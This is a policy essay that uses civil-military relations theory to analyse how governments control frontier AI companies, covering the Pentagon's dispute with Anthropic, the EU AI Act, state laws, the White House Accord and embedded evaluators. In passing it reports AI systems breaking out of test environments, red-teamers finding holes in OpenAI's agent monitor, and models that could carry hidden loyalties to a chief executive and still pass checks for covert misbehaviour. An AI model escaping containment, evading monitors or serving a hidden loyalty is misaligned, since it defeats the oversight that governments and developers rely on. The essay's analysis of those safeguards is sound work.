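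DeepSeek is a weak counterexample to the trade-off. It produced one of the world's best models in a country with extensive party control, but it belonged to a hedge fund and had attracted little official attention before R1, and the reported travel limits came after its success. Its later record will be a better test of what close political attention does to an AI company.

### The United States: commissions, stakes and procurement

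American officials have used several measures since 2025 that resemble Quinlivan's devices. For most of them, political allegiance was not the stated condition.

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines. The Army said it wanted part-time senior advisers to help it adopt commercial technology faster, and that the four would not work on matters involving their own companies.

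The executives swore the ordinary officer's oath, which is to the Constitution and not to the president. There is no public evidence that the Army considered their politics. A commission also gives the government no authority over the rest of an officer's company. If this is penetration at all, industry may be penetrating the Army, because executives whose companies want military contracts gain an inside view of their customer. The commissions could still divide the executives' loyalties. A company may find it harder to decide whether to refuse a military request when one of its senior executives is an Army officer.

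The federal government can also gain a financial interest in a company by taking an equity stake. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which it already owed Intel in grants. Officials said the deal would strengthen American chip production and give taxpayers a return. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. The deal's formal terms amount to neither penetration nor a test of allegiance.

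Less reassuringly, two weeks before the deal President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. He praised Tan after they met at the White House four days later. The demand was about China, not party loyalty, but executives elsewhere could reasonably conclude that their jobs depended partly on the president's opinion of them. Another arrangement, in steel rather than technology, went further. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a golden share that lets it block plant closures and other decisions, on grounds of national security. The company's charter gives this power to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to government departments afterwards.

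The July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models whose outputs are truthful and ideologically neutral, on the stated grounds that Americans need reliable answers from AI. It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order applies only to federal purchases and says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

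As written, the order would also exclude a model with conservative dogma built in, and it sets no conditions on a developer's own politics. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of a harmful ideology, and the officials who judge neutrality work for a president with a strong view of such programs. Whether the order in effect requires allegiance depends on how agencies apply it. Two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general showed how a demand for neutrality can serve one politician when he demanded information from four companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

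Trump demanded allegiance most clearly from a political ally, Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, had spent heavily on Trump's election campaign and had led DOGE. When Musk attacked the president's budget bill in June 2025, Trump suggested canceling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Two days later Trump told NBC News that Musk would face "very serious consequences" if he financed Democrats against Republicans who supported the bill. The complaint was not about how Musk's companies performed. The threat was apparently not settled policy, because the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the following month. Like Rifaat al-Asad, Musk also showed that an ally with his own resources can become an opponent.

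### The dismissals of 2025

Rosa Brooks writes that Trump replaced military officers with more loyal ones. Her account bears on whether a long-established democracy can move toward subjective control of its military. On February 21, 2025, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term. The same evening, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer. He also moved to replace the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

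Trump thanked Brown for his service and gave no reason for dismissing him. Hegseth said that presidents deserve to choose their own military advisers, and that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice without acting as roadblocks. Presidents do have the power to choose their military advisers, and earlier presidents used it to remove generals who had publicly criticized their policies or officials, but Brown had not publicly criticized either. Before taking office, Hegseth had called for firing Brown and any general involved in diversity programs.

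Trump chose Dan Caine to succeed Brown. Caine was a retired lieutenant general who had not held any of the commands the law normally requires. Trump had told audiences that Caine once put on a campaign hat and said he would kill for Trump. At his confirmation hearing, Caine denied ever having worn political merchandise and stressed his oath. Trump's story suggests that he valued personal loyalty, while Caine's answer suggests that the older norm still bound at least Caine himself.

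Later dismissals included the heads of two intelligence agencies. In April Trump removed General Timothy Haugh, who led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. Laura Loomer, an activist who had urged Trump to remove him, said publicly that Haugh had been disloyal to the president. The Pentagon offered no explanation. In August Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing a loss of confidence. Kruse's agency had produced an early assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, which contradicted the president's claim to have destroyed it.

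This is far from Iraq under Saddam. The Senate still confirms senior officers, and no American president commands a private army. De Bruin also warns that her research covers military coups, not leaders' attempts to stay in power, and concerns countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Still, if officers come to believe that unwelcome reports end careers, they will give the president fewer of them. If an AI company's leaders feared the president, they would have the same reason to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in a system he wanted to use.

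### What a loyal company gives a ruler

An official who fears that a chief executive might use AI to seize power could take the obvious shortcut of putting an ally in charge of the company. This has some merit, because inspectors may not understand what they are shown and a law may take years to pass, whereas an ally in the company would see its plans immediately. The rulers Quinlivan describes similarly relied on relatives because trusting family was easier than monitoring strangers.

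An ally in charge of the company might well stop it from acting against the government, but he could also give the president access to its systems. With a friendly chief executive, a president who wanted to spy on opponents or stay in office after losing an election would not need a court order or a contract that other officials could read. The ally would have reasons to help, because the next president would probably replace him, and after a first unlawful favor he might also need protection from prosecution. De Bruin found that members of a counterweight resist coups because they expect to lose their position under a new regime. The same motive would lead a company's politically appointed leaders to resist an election result.

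Defenders of such appointments can reply that voters choose a president partly so that he will impose his priorities on powerful institutions, and that nobody elected the chief executives of AI companies. Presidents already choose the civilian heads of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, often from among their supporters. Defenders can argue that if this is acceptable, similar appointments should be acceptable at a company with comparable power.

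That argument justifies political direction, but not private loyalty. A defense secretary needs the Senate's consent, takes an oath and must answer to Congress, and the next president can replace him. An ally whom a president has quietly helped into a private company has none of these obligations, and the next president cannot simply replace him. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 gave the president a more open role in a strategic technology company. With the Senate's consent, he appointed three of the fifteen directors of Comsat, a private satellite company. Shareholders chose the other twelve, so the president's appointees could watch and object but could not run the company alone.

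## Control through inspection and penalties under law

Legal oversight, the third kind of control, lets a government control a company without trusting or choosing its leaders. It depends on inspectors who can find violations of general rules, and on regulators or courts willing to punish those violations.

### Feaver's theory of working and shirking

After criticizing Huntington and Janowitz in the 1990s, Feaver offered his own theory in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treats civilians as a principal, who delegates a task, and the military as an agent, who carries it out and often knows more about it. The two sides choose in turn, and whether officers obey depends on what they want and on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them if they don't.

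1. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers. Close monitoring reveals more, but it takes effort and officers resent it.
2. Officers decide whether to work or to shirk. Working means doing what civilians would want if they knew everything the officers know. Shirking means following their own preferences instead.
3. If officers shirk, civilians may or may not find out.
4. If civilians find out, they decide whether to punish, which may cost them politically.

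Before they choose, officers consider the last two steps. The more their preferences differ from the civilians', the more they gain by shirking, and the more punishment they must expect for shirking if they are to keep working.

Civilians can monitor officers lightly, by selecting ones who share their aims or by relying on journalists and rival services to report problems. They can also monitor more heavily, by sending auditors or taking a decision back from the officers altogether. Shirking ranges from disobedience to the foot-dragging and press leaks that the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes.

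Feaver used the theory to explain a puzzle about the Cold War. Huntington had feared that the United States could not keep a large and effective military unless its liberal society became more sympathetic to military values. Society did not become more sympathetic, yet American officers obeyed civilians and the country outlasted the Soviet Union. Feaver argues that this happened because civilians could monitor officers closely without much difficulty, and because officers thought punishment likely. President Truman had given them good reason to think so in 1951, when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero.

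According to the Ashbrook Center's summary, Feaver concludes that the United States had relied on what Huntington called subjective control. Close monitoring intrudes on the professional sphere, so it is not objective control. But Truman dismissed MacArthur for publicly opposing his policy on the Korean War, a standard he could have applied to any general. Feaver's theory explains how the prospect of punishment produces obedience, whether to a tyrant or to a court.

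In the 1990s, officers and civilians still disagreed, but officers feared punishment less and shirked more. President Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam, was in a weak position to discipline popular generals. In 1993 the Joint Chiefs' resistance helped defeat his plan to let gay people serve openly. Clinton had the same legal powers as Truman, but fewer officers expected him to use them.

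### Objections to the theory

Nobody can directly observe how much punishment an officer expects. A researcher who infers it from officers' behavior assumes what the theory should prove, much as Huntington did when he measured professionalism by political restraint. It is also hard to tell shirking from honest advice. A general who says an intervention would need 100,000 troops may be exaggerating to prevent it or giving an accurate estimate.

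Fear of punishment cannot explain everything military officers do. In the 1990s they stalled and leaked but went no further, and a sense of duty explains that restraint more naturally than fear of being caught. Feaver himself was giving norms more weight by 2025.

The theory is also simplest when there is one principal. Deborah Avant had already used the idea of principals and agents in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), where she argued that the American army had more room to resist, because president and Congress shared power, than the British army had under a united cabinet. An AI company answers to even more authorities, including state governments and foreign regulators, and can play them off against one another. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a single federal framework for frontier AI. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company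 called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would give companies less opportunity to play authorities off, but it would also leave fewer authorities to object if the federal government itself were the problem.

*Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argues that as new technology lets civilians see more, officers who feel they are losing their autonomy will bargain rather than simply obey, for example over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. AI companies have likewise bargained hard over what outside evaluators may see and publish.

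### When a penalty deters

Economists have used a simple condition for deterrence since Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime, and it fits Feaver's theory well. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × q × L > G

Here p is the chance that inspectors detect a violation, q is the chance that the company is punished if they detect one, L is what the company loses if it is punished, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Applying the condition to AI companies is an extrapolation, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

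Suppose a company has a turnover of $60 billion and the maximum fine is 3 percent, or $1.8 billion. If p and q are each 0.5, the expected loss is $0.45 billion. The company would break the rule if it expected to gain more than that, perhaps by releasing a model a few months before its rivals. To deter a gain of $1 billion with the same fine, p and q would each have to rise to about 0.75.

The state could raise the penalty instead, but officials may be less willing to impose a harsh one. Suppose a regulator could ban the company from a market worth $15 billion a year. With p and q still at 0.5, the expected loss would be $3.75 billion. But customers would protest at losing the product, and the company's home government might retaliate. If officials imposed the ban only one time in ten as a result, q would fall to 0.1 and the expected loss to $0.75 billion.

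Detection is especially difficult in AI. The companies and outside evaluators who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) agreed that the science of evaluation is far from good enough to ensure that systems always behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said that test results may reveal little about behavior outside the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators also often have too little time, information and access to the model. If a regulator relies on these evaluators, p may be much lower than 0.5.

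### Why seizing power is different

A fine deters only if the regulator will still be there to collect it. Somebody who successfully seizes power can dismiss the regulator and ignore the courts, so he risks punishment only if he fails. Let s be the chance of success and V the value of the prize. An attempt then pays if

s × V > (1 − s) × q × L

The chance of detection, p, can be left out because a failed attempt to seize power would be hard to hide. Suppose the plotters would lose $60 billion if punished, and q is 0.9 because almost any surviving government would punish them. With a 0.1 chance of success, the attempt pays only if the prize is worth more than $486 billion. With a 0.3 chance, the threshold falls to $126 billion. At even odds it is $54 billion, which is less than the penalty.

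Harsher punishment is a poor way to compensate for a plot's higher chance of success. If that chance rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the penalty would have to rise from $60 billion to about $231 billion to deter the plot equally. Penalties are also limited by what people have to lose, and a chief executive who already faces life in prison and the loss of his company cannot be threatened with much more.

Early detection helps much more than larger fines. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of discovering a plot to seize power before it begins, and that discovery stops the plot and leads to the same punishment as failure. If the plot would otherwise have a chance s of success, its chance is now s × (1 − d). If inspectors would catch two plots out of three, a chance of 0.3 falls to 0.1, and the prize needed to justify the plot rises from $126 billion to $486 billion. A state worried about a seizure of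 power should therefore put more effort into prevention and early detection than into larger fines. For instance, it could check AI systems for hidden loyalties before the army uses them.

The model leaves out several factors. Few people assign a monetary value to ruling a country. Professional norms would lead some to refuse power whatever the odds, while others might want it so badly that no penalty could deter them. Plotters may also overestimate their chances. Finally, shareholders pay a company's fines, but its leader decides whether to risk them.

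The model also does not account for a leader who expects to lose everything anyway. If he believes prosecutors are about to charge him, he has less to lose by trying to seize power, and a clumsy investigation could provoke the attempt it was meant to prevent. De Bruin suspects that new rival forces provoke armies in a similar way. The model further assumes a single attempt that either succeeds or fails, but a leader might accumulate power gradually without ever doing anything that obviously counts as an attempt to seize it.

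Its largest omission is the danger that a government will use a company to seize or keep power. The official who should punish the company is in that case its accomplice, so q may be close to zero however large the fine. Deterrence then depends on courts, legislators, state governments and foreign regulators whom the head of government cannot dismiss. Dividing authority among them gives a company more freedom to act, as Avant's argument implies, but it also prevents any single ruler from calling off all the inspectors.

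### Who inspects AI companies now

As of early December 2026, frontier AI companies face both binding law and voluntary inspection. The table shows the main arrangements in Europe and the United States.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they can see | What they can impose | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, staff and the models themselves | Corrective measures, withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding requests for information since August 2026 |
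| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois | Mainly safety plans and incident reports | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California | California sued OpenAI over safety incidents in November 2026 |
| White House Accord | An auditor that each company hires | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing | First deadline December 31, 2026 |
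| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR, with smaller roles for others | For METR, most internal systems | Nothing, but METR can publish | METR's staff in place since October 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, data and staff | Nothing, but they can publish | Agreements announced in November 2026 |

### The European Union's powers

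The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any authority in the table. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. Developers must test these models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with a grace period for older models.

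The AI Office can increase pressure in stages. It begins with a formal request for information and can fine a company whose answer is incomplete or misleading, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model. It can then demand that the company reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also interview staff during an investigation, and it has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

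The office sent its first requests on August 29, after several AI systems had broken out of their test environments. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission was still reviewing replies on October 11, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. So the EU has used its power to request information but has not yet shown that it will penalize an AI developer under the Act.

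The European Commission's record under other laws suggests that it might fine AI companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million for violating the Digital Markets Act, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Such fines have angered President Trump, so the Commission has to consider possible American retaliation as well as the evidence.

Detecting violations may be harder than penalizing them. The AI Office added only 38 people to monitor developers from around the world. It is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, which would make it less dependent on what companies tell it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not define "appropriate".

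The Act also has gaps as a safeguard against a seizure of power. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its duties for general-purpose models apply only if a company places a model on the European market, so they might not cover one that an American company kept for its own executives. Withdrawing a model from that market would not stop anyone from using it in Washington.

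### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the European rules might not cover.

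Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with an annual turnover of $60 billion takes in that much about every nine minutes, and enough to cover 80 maximum penalties in less than 12 hours. The penalties alone can therefore do little to deter such a company, though the disclosures may expose it to bad publicity and to lawsuits under other laws.

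New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations, which is still small for a leading company.

Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An auditor may find incidents that a company did not report, either because it failed to notice them or because it wanted to hide them. California has since passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but incompetent one.

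In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims, but the suit gives other companies a reason to raise their estimate of q, whichever law it rests on.

These laws address accidents and misuse, and would do less against a deliberate attempt to gain power. California's Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A leader could take control of a government without causing harm on that scale. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Act offers little protection against a president who uses a company's models under a permissive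 law.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: technical controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which the others report.

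The companies hire their own auditors. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

According to a White House statement reported by CNA, members of the task force that oversees the Accord met the companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the quality of the audit will take much longer.

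It is hard to tell whether such agreements change anything. An earlier example is the set of voluntary commitments on testing and information sharing that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 from many of the same companies. When the administration was about to change, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Companies had made progress on security testing, but it was unclear whether they would have done the same work without the commitments.

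General law may still give the Accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which might include publicly claiming to follow the Accord while ignoring it. The FTC's investigation of the industry will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). General law can also hinder the Accord. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

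If a company breaks a promise to the president and the law sets no penalty, the only official response left is the president's displeasure. He may direct that at a company that neglected its audits or at one that criticized him. Such a promise therefore protects less against subjective control than a modest statute would.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". As late as October 5, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe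 all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's eventual terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are fairly generous. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted.

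Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Those on the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic also chose Faculty as an evaluator, although Faculty's owner, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

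OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. METR is examining misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce is spending six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is analyzing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

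Assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

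According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Zvi welcomes the program but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An inspector under legal oversight would normally check this first.

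Outside reviewers have nonetheless found faults and published them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updates* records that in October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Both companies gave critics access and let them publish embarrassing results, which is more than the Accord's text requires.

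According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the agency behind them can order it to change its conduct. METR can only publish, so any penalty must come from someone else who reads its findings. That could be the European Commission, since it has already asked developers about their use of outside evaluators.

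The evaluators also look mainly for AI systems that disobey the company. At OpenAI, Apollo assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A system that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be doing what its developer intended, so it could pass that assessment. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine who gave and who approved the training instructions, and they would need a legal right to do so even if the chief executive objected.

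## Judging which kind of control a democracy is using

Saddam Hussein's control of his army is easy to classify, but democratic governments are harder to judge because their officials can nearly always cite a statute and give a public reason.

### Four questions

The test below is an original construction based on Huntington's distinction, and there is no published study of how well it works.

1. Does the measure empower a lawful office, or a particular person or party? A power belongs to an office if the next holder, from whatever party, would inherit it with the same limits.
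2. Does it turn on conduct or on allegiance? One way to check is to ask whether officials would treat a company differently if it had done the same thing but supported the other side.
3. Does it leave technical judgment with the company? Technical judgment covers how to build a system, how to test it and what it can reliably do. It does not cover what a government should use the system for.
4. Can the company contest it before an independent court? The right to sue is worth more if a judge can suspend the measure before it ruins the company.

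The question about allegiance matters most. A measure that depends on allegiance is subjective control even if a statute authorizes it and a court reviews it. The question about technical judgment mainly separates objective control from legal oversight. A lawsuit makes these questions easier to answer because officials have to give reasons and hand over documents, but access to a court does not by itself show which kind of control is being used.

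The test works best on one measure at a time, because a government may do several things to a company in the same week, and they may not all be the same kind of control.

### The contract and the deadline

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suits the test because the litigation made much of the record public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts the two sides mostly did not dispute.

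American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

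In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei then spent three months exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

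Amodei wanted the exception for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it. On surveillance, the other exception, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a danger to national security with forcing it to supply Claude because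 national security depends on it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The president's order and the two statutes

On February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered even work unrelated to defense.

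Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, accepting use for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but OpenAI tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic's exceptions would have applied even to lawful uses. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

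The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, so secondary accounts differ over which one it used. Hegseth made determinations under both on March 3, and Anthropic received separate notices the next day. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording of the two laws, which turned out to be important.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
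| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
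| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to do so by the time it announced the designation.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation. The government appealed, but both sides then asked the appeals court to wait for the ruling in Washington.

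Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on most points. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that § 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling led to a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

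In the Washington case, by contrast, three judges declined on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

The same judges upheld the exclusion in September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The ETV Bharat article *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the majority read § 4713 as applying regardless of good intentions.

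Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she objected that a contractor would now have to agree to the defense secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

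For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but the rest of the federal government may use it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government "only had to win once" to put contractors at risk.

### An elected government controlling its supplier

Hegseth and Michael describe the dispute as one about democratic control. Voters elect the president, who answers for how the military fights, but they did not elect Amodei. In his February 27 post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned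 with Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

The general demand for "any lawful use" fits this reading well, since it applied to every supplier. So does Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the meeting the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. If he is right, a commander might have needed a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Even on her interpretation, the company would have decided when to make the exception.

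The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might build into Claude. Michael first claimed that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", so examining the version in use was not enough.

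This fear is reasonable and close to Forethought's warning about hidden loyalties, but it applies to every company that supplies AI to the military. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque model, and it already tests each version before deployment. If those tests are too weak, the obvious remedy is to require better ones from all suppliers, which would be legal oversight.

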